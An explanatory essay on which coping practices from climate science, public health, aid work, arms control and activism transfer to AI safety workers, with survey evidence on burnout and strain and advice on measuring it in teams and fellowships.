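# Which coping lessons from other high-stakes professions transfer to AI safety work

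## The professions compared and the basic ideas about coping

AI safety work is research, policy, field-building and operations meant to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. These harms range from criminals using an AI model to attack computer networks to people losing control of systems more capable than they are. The work can wear people down, and the advice they get often points to climate science, public health, nuclear weapons and arms control, humanitarian aid, and activism, professions whose members also face a grave threat or an endless task.

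Only some of that advice will transfer. A practice transfers if it helped in one profession and also helps in AI safety work, by the same mechanism. For example, a rule against evening email might protect nurses by letting them stop thinking about the ward. The rule would transfer to AI safety researchers only if it also let them stop thinking about work. It wouldn't help a researcher who closes the inbox and then lies in bed worrying about the next generation of models.

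### Who does AI safety work, and where

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems and also employ people to make those systems safe. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how models arrive at their answers, train them to behave as intended and write company policy on what may be released. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, puts the count at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at four companies (the fourth is xAI), and objects that nobody has defined what the count measures. The objection is fair, since other counts of company safety staff are far lower.

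Outside the companies, non-profits such as Redwood Research do technical work, while think tanks and campaign groups work on policy. Professors and doctoral students study AI safety at universities. Governments have set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, of whom 66 worked or studied in academia, 18 in non-profits, seven in industry and two in government. A third had two years' experience or less. The survey probably underrepresents company staff.

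Many researchers enter the field through fellowships, which are short, paid and hard to get into. MATS (2026), one of the best known, advertised a ten-week programme for that autumn with a stipend of $5,000 a month, money for computing, housing and meals, and mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. A fellow may therefore have ten weeks to impress the people who could offer the next job. Operations staff handle contracts, hiring and events, while field-builders run the fellowships, advise newcomers and guide donors. Both kinds of job often require so much knowledge of the field that employers struggle to hire from outside it.

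### The five comparison groups

Climate scientists measure and project the warming of the planet, mostly at universities and public research bodies, and many have spent whole careers issuing warnings that governments acted on slowly. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that both debates centre on a point of no return, that both have prominent voices who expect the worst, and that the main obstacle in both may be a lack of political will more than a lack of technical solutions. These similarities between the problems are a reason to ask how climate scientists cope, but they don't show whether climate scientists' daily work resembles that of someone testing language models.

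Public health staff during COVID-19 tracked the virus, advised governments, traced contacts and organised vaccination without knowing when the emergency would end. The comparison with AI safety rests on urgency, because these staff had to make fast decisions on poor evidence, with lives at stake and new facts every week. Research on the period often looked at hospital clinicians instead. *Organizational Justice, Professional Identification, Empathy, and Meaningful Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*, for example, covers physicians and nurses. Most AI safety work is closer to reading case counts than to treating patients.

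Nuclear weapons scientists designed the bombs, and arms controllers, some of them former designers, tried to limit what governments did with them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat belonged to both groups. He left the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and later helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament. These experts are relevant because, like many in AI safety, they gained their knowledge inside the enterprise that frightened them. The headline of Criddle (2023), *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'*, suggests that AI executives have drawn the parallel themselves, but a similarity between dangers is again not evidence about coping.

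Humanitarian aid workers bring food, shelter, medical care and protection to people in wars and disasters, often far from home and on short contracts. They resemble AI safety workers more in how they are employed than in the threat they face. Both groups join mission-driven organisations, move from one fixed-term contract to the next, and find it hard to justify a day off while the need continues.

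Social and environmental activists campaign, organise and protest, many of them unpaid, for goals they may not reach for decades, if ever. They work in close-knit movements where friends, allies and critics are often the same people, as in much of AI safety. The two groups overlap in organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

### Four features that may set AI safety apart

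Many AI safety workers expect that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within a few years (a view called "short timelines"), and some expect a catastrophe to come with it. Their community is small and closed, so a person's colleagues, friends, funders and future employers may all know one another. Progress is hard to see because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen. Many of the jobs are also in the industry that worries them.

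A resignation in September 2026 illustrated how someone can work in the AI industry while holding short timelines. Jacob Coxon had researched the training of AI models for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his claim on leaving that the people who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His estimate differs somewhat from Coxon's claim, because it covers a longer period and is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon also described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks well but being "locked in a race".

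Two employees of one company don't represent the whole field, and many people in it expect longer timelines. But people well outside the AI companies also expect short ones. makataomu (2026), who is early in their career and far from the main AI safety networks, put off writing *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* for about six months, partly because timelines seemed short.

The line between industry and government work is also blurred, because government employees can end up working to AI companies' schedules. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying the Financial Times in *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* (a headline about AI company staff complaining of stress), describes a punishing schedule of tests on unreleased models at the UK institute.

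Each of the four features has some precedent. Weapons designers also worked on the weapons they feared, and activists also work in small, closed circles. AI safety workers may be unusual in facing all four at once.

### Burnout, chronic strain and clinical disorder

*Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes burnout as a prolonged response to chronic stressors on the job. It has three parts: exhaustion, cynical detachment from the work, and a sense of being ineffective. The concept came from research on caregiving jobs, where the norm was to put others first and work whatever hours that took. Psychologists later reworded the standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, to suit any occupation.

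The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout by nearly the same three parts. It classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. A parent who lies awake over what AI may do to their children's future is suffering, but that fear alone is not burnout under this definition, and a lighter workload may do nothing to relieve it.

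Researchers still disagree about what burnout includes. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* cites this lack of consensus as one reason burnout is not classified as a medical condition. Questionnaires also reflect the disagreement, even within one profession. The study of physicians and nurses on organizational justice counted two parts, exhaustion and disengagement, and treated inefficacy as a possible consequence. *Latent profile analysis of burnout, depression, and anxiety symptoms*, on Chinese medical staff who had worked on the COVID-19 front line, counted all three as parts of burnout. Burnout rates from two such studies therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

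Much of what AI safety workers complain of is chronic strain, which is milder than burnout. People with chronic strain have lasting trouble with rest, motivation and boundaries, but they still function and have no clinical disorder. An example is a policy researcher who meets every deadline but has not had a weekend free of work for a year and can no longer say why the work appeals. *Latent burnout profiles* (Leiter and Maslach, 2016) found a similar group when it sorted people in two large datasets by their scores on the three parts of burnout. Besides the burned-out and the engaged, it found people who scored high on only one part, and it called those who scored high only on exhaustion "overextended". They are tired but have not become cynical or lost faith in their own competence. This group matches chronic strain only loosely, since exhaustion scores give little information about boundaries.

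A clinical disorder, such as major depression or an anxiety disorder, is a condition that clinicians diagnose against set criteria and can treat. Burnout and depression overlap a good deal, and someone who mistakes depression for burnout may change jobs when they need a doctor. It is easy to misread the signs in oneself. For example, makataomu had a tendency towards depressive feelings and suicidal thoughts for many years, and repeatedly mistook the signs of trouble for failures of discipline. Anyone with suicidal thoughts needs professional help at once, whatever set them off, and no coping lesson from another profession replaces that help.

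### Risk and protective factors

A risk factor is a condition associated with more psychological harm, and a protective factor is one associated with less. Maslach and Leiter sort the workplace factors for burnout into six areas: workload, control over work, reward, community, fairness, and the fit between personal and organisational values. The same area can be either a risk or a protective factor. Community, for example, is protective when colleagues trust one another but a risk when conflict among them goes unresolved.

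Most of the evidence shows only correlation. Maslach and Leiter say that researchers have rarely tested the causal assumptions directly. Most studies question people once and rely on self-reports. If exhausted staff report heavy workloads, the work may have exhausted them, or exhaustion may make an ordinary workload feel heavy. Poor health and burnout also contribute to each other.

The study of physicians and nurses examined meaningful work as a possible protection against burnout, but loss of idealism is itself a sign of burnout. A survey that finds less burnout among people who see meaning in their work may therefore have partly measured the same thing twice.

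### Three kinds of coping

*Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) defines coping as a person's constantly changing efforts, in thought and action, to manage demands they judge to tax or exceed their resources. Psychologists count these efforts as coping whether or not they succeed, though in everyday speech the word means bearing up well. According to the theory, two judgements shape the efforts. In primary appraisal, a person asks what is at stake, such as a loved one's safety, self-respect or a goal at work. In secondary appraisal, they ask what can be done, and may conclude that they can change the situation, have to accept it, need to know more before acting, or must hold back from what they want to do.

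In this theory, coping has two functions. Problem-focused coping acts on whatever causes the distress, and emotion-focused coping regulates the distress itself. In an earlier study by Folkman and Lazarus, middle-aged men and women used both in more than 98% of the stressful events they reported. The balance shifted with secondary appraisal. People used more problem-focused coping when they thought they could change the situation, and more emotion-focused coping when they thought they could not. These findings describe what people tend to do but don't show what works.

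Scammell and DivineMango (2022) compiled posts on how people stay emotionally balanced while working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. In one post, Jeffrey Ladish borrows a habit from the card game Magic, in which a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays towards them. A researcher who looks for such openings and works on one is acting on the problem. In another post, Richard Ngo tries to calm his fear rather than reduce the danger. He promises the part of himself that fears death that he will keep trying to stay alive even if it becomes less scared.

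The research behind these two kinds of coping may not apply well to AI safety work. The 1986 study followed 75 married couples in one Californian county, all white, reasonably well off and with a child at home, and asked each person about the most stressful event of the past week. Most such events end, and people can say how they turned out. A threat that lasts for years, and that no single worker can resolve, is a different sort of stress.

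The third kind of coping, based on meaning, came from research on chronic stress. *Positive affect and the other side of coping*, by Susan Folkman and Judith Moskowitz, reviewed findings that people under chronic stress feel good as well as bad, and that meaning-based coping supports the good feelings. In a 2008 review, Folkman wrote that people find benefits in what has happened and remind themselves of them, adapt their goals, reorder their priorities, and give ordinary events a positive meaning. She judged these processes to be distinct from the ones that regulate distress, so someone who fails to calm a fear can still have a good evening with their children. This distinction is the reason to count meaning-based coping as a third kind.

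The last item on that list has a close parallel in the compilation by Scammell and DivineMango. At a winter gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area in December 2022, Clara Collier read from an essay that C. S. Lewis wrote about living with the atomic bomb. Lewis wrote that if the bomb came, people should be working, bathing the children or playing tennis at the time. He asks his readers to treat such activities as worth doing even though they don't make the bomb less likely, and he doesn't ask them to feel calm about it. The compilers warn that an approach that suits one person may harm another, and the posts they gathered are testimony unsupported by measurement.

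Most working days call for more than one kind of coping, because the same job contains parts a person can change and parts they cannot. A safety tester has no say over a rival company's release date, but a manager can move some of the evaluations due in one week. Giving the tester a breathing exercise instead helps them tolerate a workload that the manager could have changed.

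## Measuring the strain before choosing a remedy

Anyone choosing between such remedies needs to know what people complain of and how common each complaint is. The most detailed recent figures for people in and around AI safety come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools and tests. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on very large problems.

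### What Greenberg asked and what people answered

The respondents worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), AI safety, animal welfare, or building the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the sample size as about 80.

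Greenberg showed people a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced. The median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share who picked it | 95% interval if 80 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
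| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% |

The right-hand column gives a range for each percentage to allow for chance. For the top row, the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 80), or 0.052, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 68% gives a range of about 58% to 78%. With only 60 answers, the range would be 56% to 80%. The ranges for impostor feelings, burnout, guilt and anxiety overlap almost entirely, so another sample could easily put those four in a different order.

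Of the respondents, 52% said the challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness at work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, and most of the trouble was chronic strain.

The 59% burnout figure is the share of respondents who said they had "some experience with burnout". Someone who had a bad spell three years ago could reasonably have picked that answer, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are burned out now. Greenberg also pointed out that people mean different things by "burnout".

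The list also raised the numbers. When Greenberg let people describe their challenges in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, compared with 22% who picked it from the list. About 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship trouble, although 32% had picked loneliness from the list and 28% had picked relationship trouble. A list reminds people of troubles they would not have brought up, while people answering an open question mostly mention whatever is on their minds that day. Greenberg warned that the most common challenges are not necessarily the most severe.

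Another question was about how hard the work had been on people's mental health, but it had no option for those whose mental health had improved. A couple of respondents objected that hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems and that working on the issue had largely relieved it. Because respondents couldn't report a benefit, the answers overstate the average harm.

### How self-selection distorts the figures

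Clearer Thinking posted an open call on an effective altruism forum for a survey about "psychological challenges" in high-impact work. The survey took five to 15 minutes, and people who were struggling may have been more willing to spend that time than people who were content. The call also invited people who no longer did such work, some of whom may have left because of the strain. Both factors would push the percentages up. But the worst affected may have stopped reading forums or lacked the energy for another form, which would push the percentages down.

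If people who cannot switch off were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of about 41% would produce the 68% that Greenberg found. If they were half as likely to respond, the true rate would be about 81%. Both figures fall outside the interval of 58% to 78% because it accounts only for random sampling error. A larger sample from the same kind of call would narrow the interval but would not reduce the error from unequal response rates.

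The percentages also combine people working on different causes, so they don't show whether AI safety workers are better or worse off than people who work on factory farming. They are most useful to a team lead as a list of problems to ask about, but are a poor guide to how many people on a particular team have each one.

### How the question changes the answer

Two reasonable questions can give very different impressions of the same people. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 249 researchers who work on climate change in Chile, which has had a long drought and severe fires. They told respondents that climate change anxiety meant emotional distress over the expected impacts of climate change, then asked how often they felt it, from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The mean was 3.36, above the midpoint of 3.

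They then presented statements about impairment, adapted from a published scale, such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep". On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the mean response was 1.94, or roughly "almost never". Statements about thoughts and emotions averaged 1.84, and those about daily functioning averaged 2.14. Half the researchers never had trouble sleeping because of climate change, and about two thirds never had nightmares about it.

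The two results are compatible, because people can feel distressed often and still sleep, work and enjoy their families. Answers to the two measures also had a correlation of 0.66. But a centre director might hire a counsellor after seeing only the 3.36, or do nothing after seeing only the 1.94.

The share of climate researchers counted as distressed also depends on the frequency threshold. About 83% of the researchers felt distress at least sometimes, 47% felt it frequently or every day, and 10% felt it every day. Similarly, 30.5% reported interference with work or study at least sometimes, but only 3.6% reported it almost always or always.

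That 3.6% and the 52% of Greenberg's respondents whose effectiveness had suffered don't show that existential risk is far harder on people than climate change, because the questions differed. Greenberg asked about the psychological challenges of the work in general, while the Chilean researchers answered only about their concerns over climate change. A climate scientist worn out by grant applications would count in Greenberg's figure but not in the Chilean one. Sapiains and colleagues had also dropped the statement closest to Greenberg's question, about being unable to work to one's potential, because they judged it too similar to others on the scale.

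Age complicates comparisons further. Climate anxiety was lower among older researchers (a correlation of −0.36), and people with more than ten years in the field scored 1.70, compared with 1.98 for those with less than two. Because the survey was done only once, it's unclear whether older researchers learned to cope, belong to a less anxious generation, or are the ones who stayed after the most anxious people their age left. In a field as young as AI safety, high distress may partly reflect how many people are early in their careers.

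### Is the cause existential risk or the job?

Greenberg's figures started an argument about what causes the distress. One side thinks it comes mostly from ordinary working conditions, such as long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. They suspect that people attribute it to worry about the fate of humanity partly because that is more flattering than blaming a bad job market.

The best evidence is the resemblance to early academic careers. In a 2019 survey of 6,320 doctoral students by the journal *Nature*, 49% reported a culture of long hours at their university. In a study of 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent impostor thoughts. When *Nature* surveyed 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey.

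These matches are loose. Each pairs two differently worded questions, and the person who proposed them found them with an AI chatbot. Symptom questionnaires should allow a fairer comparison, and they seem, if anything, to show worse mental health in academia. A meta-analysis covering 15,626 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%, while Greenberg found very few probable cases of either disorder.

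The other side accepts the resemblance but argues that the distress has a different cause. Academia has poor pay, too many PhDs for the posts available and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so on this view, if its people are just as distressed, something else must be responsible, most likely daily exposure to possible catastrophe. People on this side add that academia has known about its problem for decades without solving it, so it has few proven remedies to offer.

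That argument fails if jobs in AI safety are insecure too, and many are. Fellowships last weeks or months. MATS now runs three a year, and the safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced lasts just under five months. Programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the places turn over every few months and the estimate probably misses a few thousand jobs elsewhere. Even so, many people in the field must be on short terms at any one time.

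Clay manually reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* He found that 21.5% had done another fellowship at some point and that 11.1% had done one afterwards. The share who did one afterwards ranged from 6.9% at MATS to 20.2% at ERA, another research fellowship. These figures somewhat understate how many people do more than one fellowship, because the dataset includes current fellows who have had no time to start another. Even so, 11.1% is too low to show that most fellows keep moving from one fellowship to the next.

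Job outcomes are more informative, but the data cover very few people. MATS followed up with one group of 18 people five months after the extension that many fellows take up following the main programme. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The unemployed made up 17% of the group, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 39%. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety positions for the number of interested researchers. *Where do MATS alumni go?* has a larger sample of 123 former fellows, but they opted in, and the paper warns that they lean heavily towards the engaged and successful. Surveys of this sort therefore probably make careers look more secure than they are.

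So the claim that AI safety workers are free of academia's job insecurity looks wrong, at least for newcomers. But we can't conclude that insecurity causes their distress, because none of these data include both a fellow's contract and the same fellow's state of mind.

In Greenberg's survey, many more people picked impostor feelings than fear of death, which suggests that ordinary causes are more common. But even an ordinary-sounding complaint can come from the stakes of the work. One respondent explained that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". On a checklist, that person would look like anyone else who can't switch off. The importance of the work may also cause both the long hours and the worry, because it is why many people joined.

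Evidence from other mission-driven fields doesn't separate the causes of strain either. In the Life in Conservation survey, 41.3% of 2,281 conservationists working in 125 countries reported high or very high psychological distress. The survey wasn't about AI, but many conservationists watch species and habitats disappear, so their stakes are high too.

A survey could settle whether ordinary causes or existential risk dominate by recording each person's distress, working hours, months left on contract and expected date of dangerous AI. If ordinary causes dominate, people with permanent posts should be doing much better than people on short contracts, regardless of when they expect dangerous AI. People who expect it soon should be doing worse even in secure jobs if existential risk dominates. Until someone runs this survey, a funder has reason to look at contracts (the section on working conditions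 explains how) without assuming that longer ones will remove the fear of AI.

### What to ask, and when

A team or fellowship can measure its strain in about ten minutes per person, using two symptom questionnaires, a burnout scale and a few questions it writes itself.

The GAD-7 measures anxiety. People rate how often they have had each of seven symptoms, such as being unable to stop worrying, in the past two weeks, and each answer scores 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for referring someone to a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis. When Robert Spitzer and colleagues introduced the questionnaire in 2006, that threshold identified 89% of patients with generalised anxiety disorder and wrongly flagged 18% of those without it. In a group of 100 people of whom five have the disorder, it would flag about four of the five and 17 of the others, so a manager who reported all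 21 as clinical cases would be wrong about most of them.

The PHQ-9 does the same for depression, with nine symptoms and a maximum score of 27. Its usual threshold is also 10. The last question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and nobody can follow up with a person who answers yes anonymously. A team without a clinician to run the survey should use the PHQ-8, which leaves that question out. Everyone who takes either version should get contact details for a crisis line and a doctor or therapist, whatever they answer.

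The general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory has 16 questions and scores the three parts of burnout separately, but the publisher charges for it. The Copenhagen Burnout Inventory is free, and its seven questions on work-related burnout deal mainly with exhaustion. A team that uses only those seven should report the result as exhaustion, not burnout. Using the same scale in every round matters more than finding the perfect one.

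None of these questionnaires gives a clear picture of chronic strain, so the team should add questions about it. "On how many of the past 14 evenings did you stop thinking about work?" is better than "Do you struggle to switch off?", because people can count evenings. It also helps to ask people whether the work has made their mental health better, worse or neither, which gives them the option that Greenberg's respondents lacked.

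The first round has to come before anything changes, to give later rounds a baseline. After that, twice a year is enough for permanent staff. A ten-week fellowship might run rounds in week one, in week eight and three months after the end, when some fellows will be looking for work. Because the symptom questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, a round just before a big deadline mostly measures strain from the deadline. Teams also tend to start measuring after a bad spell, and bad spells often pass without any remedy. If several teams plan the same change, half can start a few months later, so that improvement in the teams still waiting shows how much would have happened anyway.

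### Keeping answers anonymous in a small team

Leaving names off a survey may not keep answers anonymous in a team of eight. If the form asks for age, gender and role, there may be only one woman under 30 in policy, and her colleagues will know which answers are hers. This is worse in a community as close-knit as AI safety, where whoever reads the results may later be her referee.

Someone outside the team should therefore hold the answers, preferably someone with no say over anyone's job or grant. The form should not store email addresses or exact completion times, and the team should ask only for personal details it plans to use. Questions about contracts and timelines belong in surveys that span many organisations.

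A sensible rule is to report no results for groups of fewer than ten people. If a manager of seven hears that one person scored as severely depressed, the manager will probably try to guess who it is. Even in larger groups, comparing a team's average before and after one person leaves can give a fair idea of what that person answered. Someone should paraphrase written comments before sharing them, since colleagues recognise each other's style. Taking part has to be voluntary, and fellowships should keep the scores out of their selection decisions.

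### How many people it takes to see a change

Suppose 59% of a group report burnout, a programme introduces some remedy, and burnout in the next group is 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.59 − 0.45)² ≈ 196.

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A slightly more exact formula gives 199 people per group, or about 400 in all. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, so comparing one cohort with the next would reliably detect a fall in burnout only if it were at least about 18 points, to 41% or lower. With 20 people in each group, burnout would have to drop below 20% to be detected reliably.

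A survey needs fewer people if it asks the same ones twice. If 22% recovered between the rounds and 8% became burned out, the net fall would again be 14 points, and about 120 people would be enough. But someone has to link each person's two answers, usually through a code that respondents make up themselves, which is another reason to keep the data away from the team. Colleagues also share managers and deadlines, so their answers tend to be similar, and a study that gives the remedy to whole teams needs more people than the formula gives. With teams of ten, even a slight similarity within teams (an intraclass correlation of 0.05) raises the number needed from 200 per group to 290.

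Few AI safety organisations have that many people, so they would have to pool their data. They would give the same questionnaires in the same weeks and have one outside body hold the answers. Fellowships are well placed to start because they take in new groups every few months. In the meantime, a team of ten can act on what it learns without waiting for statistically significant results.

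## Judging whether another profession's lesson fits

Once a team has measured its strain, it has to choose a remedy, and most of those it hears about come from other professions. Researchers who study aid workers recommend peer support, some climate scientists consider dark humour essential, and public health researchers urge managers to let people take time off. Any of these may help in its original profession but fail in AI safety. Four questions can help a team judge whether a remedy fits before it spends money or risks goodwill on it.

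1. Does the stressor that the practice relieves also occur in AI safety work?
2. Would the practice work there by the same mechanism?
3. Did anyone test the practice in trials, or does it only go with better health?
4. Could short timelines, a closed community, hidden progress or a job inside the industry turn the practice harmful?

### Using the four questions

Judging whether a lesson fits requires naming the specific stressor it addresses. "Burnout" is too broad, because many different conditions can cause it. An aid agency can relieve strain by giving field staff a private room and a reliable phone line home, but these won't help a tired policy researcher in London who already has both.

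To check the mechanism, it helps to write one sentence explaining why the practice works, then check whether each step would hold in the new setting. Time off helps a contact tracer because a colleague takes over the calls, so the tracer can stop thinking about them and comes back to an ordinary week. When a researcher who runs an experiment alone takes time off, the work stops but the conference deadline stays the same, so the week after the holiday is worse than the week before it. Leave could still help this researcher, but only if the manager also moves the deadline.

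Trials matter because an association can have more than one explanation. Staff who take holidays may be less depressed because they rest, or depressed staff may fall behind and feel unable to take time off. A randomised trial assigns the practice by lottery, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and a later difference between them probably comes from the practice. Little of the evidence on the five professions comes from such trials. An association and a plausible mechanism are reason enough to try a change that is easy to make and undo, such as dropping a weekly meeting. A compulsory programme, or one that asks people to reveal something private, needs better evidence.

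A practice that is reasonable in another profession can also do harm in AI safety. Lopes Cardozo, Gotway Crawford and colleagues (2012), in *Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers*, found that aid workers with a history of mental illness had about four times the odds of anxiety symptoms, and they advised agencies to consider that history when recruiting and preparing staff. In a field where employers and funders know one another, applicants would soon learn to hide their history, and would then find it hard to ask for help once hired. Rejecting applicants because of their history may also be illegal. It would be safer to tell every new employee how to get confidential support, without asking who needs it.

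If the stressor is absent or the mechanism fails, the team should not adopt the practice, even if it did well in trials. If the stressor is present and the mechanism works, but nobody has run a trial, the team should pilot the practice and take measurements before and after. If one of the four features makes the practice dangerous, the team can try to change the dangerous part, and should drop the practice if nothing useful remains.

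### What wears down aid workers and public health staff

Unlike most researchers in this area, Lopes Cardozo and her colleagues followed the same people over time. They surveyed 212 international staff of non-governmental organisations before a posting of three to 12 months, on their return, and again three to six months later, when 73% still took part. The share with symptoms of depression above the scale's cut-off rose from 10.4% before the posting to 19.5% after it, and was still 20.1% in the last survey. A single survey could not have shown whether the symptoms came from the posting or from the sort of person who volunteers for one. But the study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home, and the 27% who dropped out may have been doing better or worse than the rest.

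The researchers also measured chronic stress from conditions including heavy workload, lack of recognition, poor housing and threatening checkpoints. Each extra point on this measure was associated with 1.11 times the odds of high emotional exhaustion (95% interval 1.04 to 1.19). Because these ratios multiply, someone five points higher would have about 1.7 times the odds. Each extra point of social support was associated with 11% lower odds of depression. Traumatic events, such as a kidnapping or the murder of a colleague, also seemed to be associated with more depression on return, but that link weakened within months, and the estimates were imprecise.

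Workload and recognition are familiar problems in AI safety, but checkpoints are not. The scale adds all of them into one score, so the result doesn't show that overwork alone would do the same harm. *Psychosocial model of burnout among humanitarian aid workers in Bangladesh* reports a survey of 111 aid workers in which exposure to adversity and workplace stressors had separate statistical paths to burnout. This suggests that a bad workplace can wear people down even without danger outside it. But the survey took place only once, so the direction of those paths is an assumption of the model.

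In the cohort, aid workers with a more positive view of their organisation had slightly higher odds of anxiety symptoms, which is a reason to doubt that devotion to an employer protects people. Lopes Cardozo and her colleagues suggest that such people may blame themselves when the work goes badly. They tested many factors, so the association could be due to chance, but their explanation would apply equally to a young researcher who admires their organisation.

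For public health staff, the main evidence comes from two large surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the spring of 2021, Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues surveyed 26,174 people in state, tribal, local and territorial health departments for *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation* (2021). Of these, 52.8% reported symptoms of at least one of the conditions in the title during the previous two weeks. Symptoms of depression were about twice as common among people who worked more than 60 hours a week (45.6%) as among those who worked 40 or fewer (23.5%). They were also about twice as common among people who couldn't take time off when they needed it (44.1%) as among those who could (22.6%).

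The reasons people gave for not taking time off are more useful than the percentages. Of those who couldn't take time off, 64% feared falling behind, 61% had nobody to cover for them and 59% felt guilty, while only 18% said their employer did not allow it. Respondents could give several reasons, but for most of them a more generous leave policy would not have removed any. People also feel guilty and fear falling behind when there is no pandemic, so this finding is one of the closer matches to AI safety in any of the five professions.

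A year later, Koné, Horter and colleagues repeated the survey with 26,069 people (*Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation*, 2022). Depression had fallen from 30.8% to 27.7%, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 36.8% to 28.4%. Only 29% remembered answering the first survey, so part of the fall may be due to a change in who responded. Depression was again half as common among people who had time off. Among the quarter who said their employer had increased support for mental health, 20.7% had symptoms of depression, compared with 30.4% of the others.

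Neither survey can show that time off or support caused the difference. Membership associations and supervisors passed along the survey links, so nobody knows who chose not to answer. The researchers also compared one factor at a time, although people who work 60-hour weeks are probably the same people who can't take a day off. Someone who is depressed may also not notice or credit what their employer has done.

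### Climate scientists and university staff

Calabria and Marks (2024), in *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, reviewed publications on the emotional lives of climate scientists. Their sources range from a survey of 215 Lithuanian climate experts to personal essays by individual scientists. They refer to 17 publications in the text but list 21 in their table, and at least three of these analysed letters from the same project, in which scientists wrote about how climate change made them feel. They did not assess the quality of the publications, which is not required in scoping reviews because these are meant to map a subject. The review therefore catalogues what climate scientists report and cannot show which habits protect them.

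The stressors in the catalogue are constant contact with alarming findings, public attacks, and governments that fail to act. In one survey of 92 authors for the UN's climate panel, 61% had felt anxiety, grief or distress over climate change, and 21% felt it often. To keep going, some scientists distanced themselves from what they knew. One marvelled at "how much I actually know but how much I can put aside". Others relied on graveyard humour when attacked, or on their interest in the science. Many preferred to work on solutions, and few reported exploring their feelings to understand them.

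All of this evidence comes from people who stayed in climate science. One scientist remarked that anyone whom the attacks get down is "no longer a climate scientist", and the sample leaves out people who quit for that reason. If humour and distance failed half of those who tried them, and that half left, the other half would still recommend them warmly. Calabria and Marks themselves point out that suppressing emotion may do long-term harm that nobody has measured in this group.

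Keeping work separate from the rest of life also depends on having company outside work. A climate modeller may come home to a partner who teaches music and friends who never mention emissions. An AI safety researcher who lives with three colleagues has the same stressor but may lack that break from it, so the habit can fail even though it sounds easy to copy.

*Eco-Anxiety in Higher Education Professionals* (Steele, 2025) looks more closely at governments' failure to act, using a survey of 556 academics, researchers and university leaders in 51 countries. Respondents who rated government responses one standard deviation more inadequate tended to worry 0.48 standard deviations more about climate change. Worry was less strongly linked to how inadequate they thought their own university's response was. Respondents chose to take part and answered only once, so the survey can't show that government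 inaction causes the worry.

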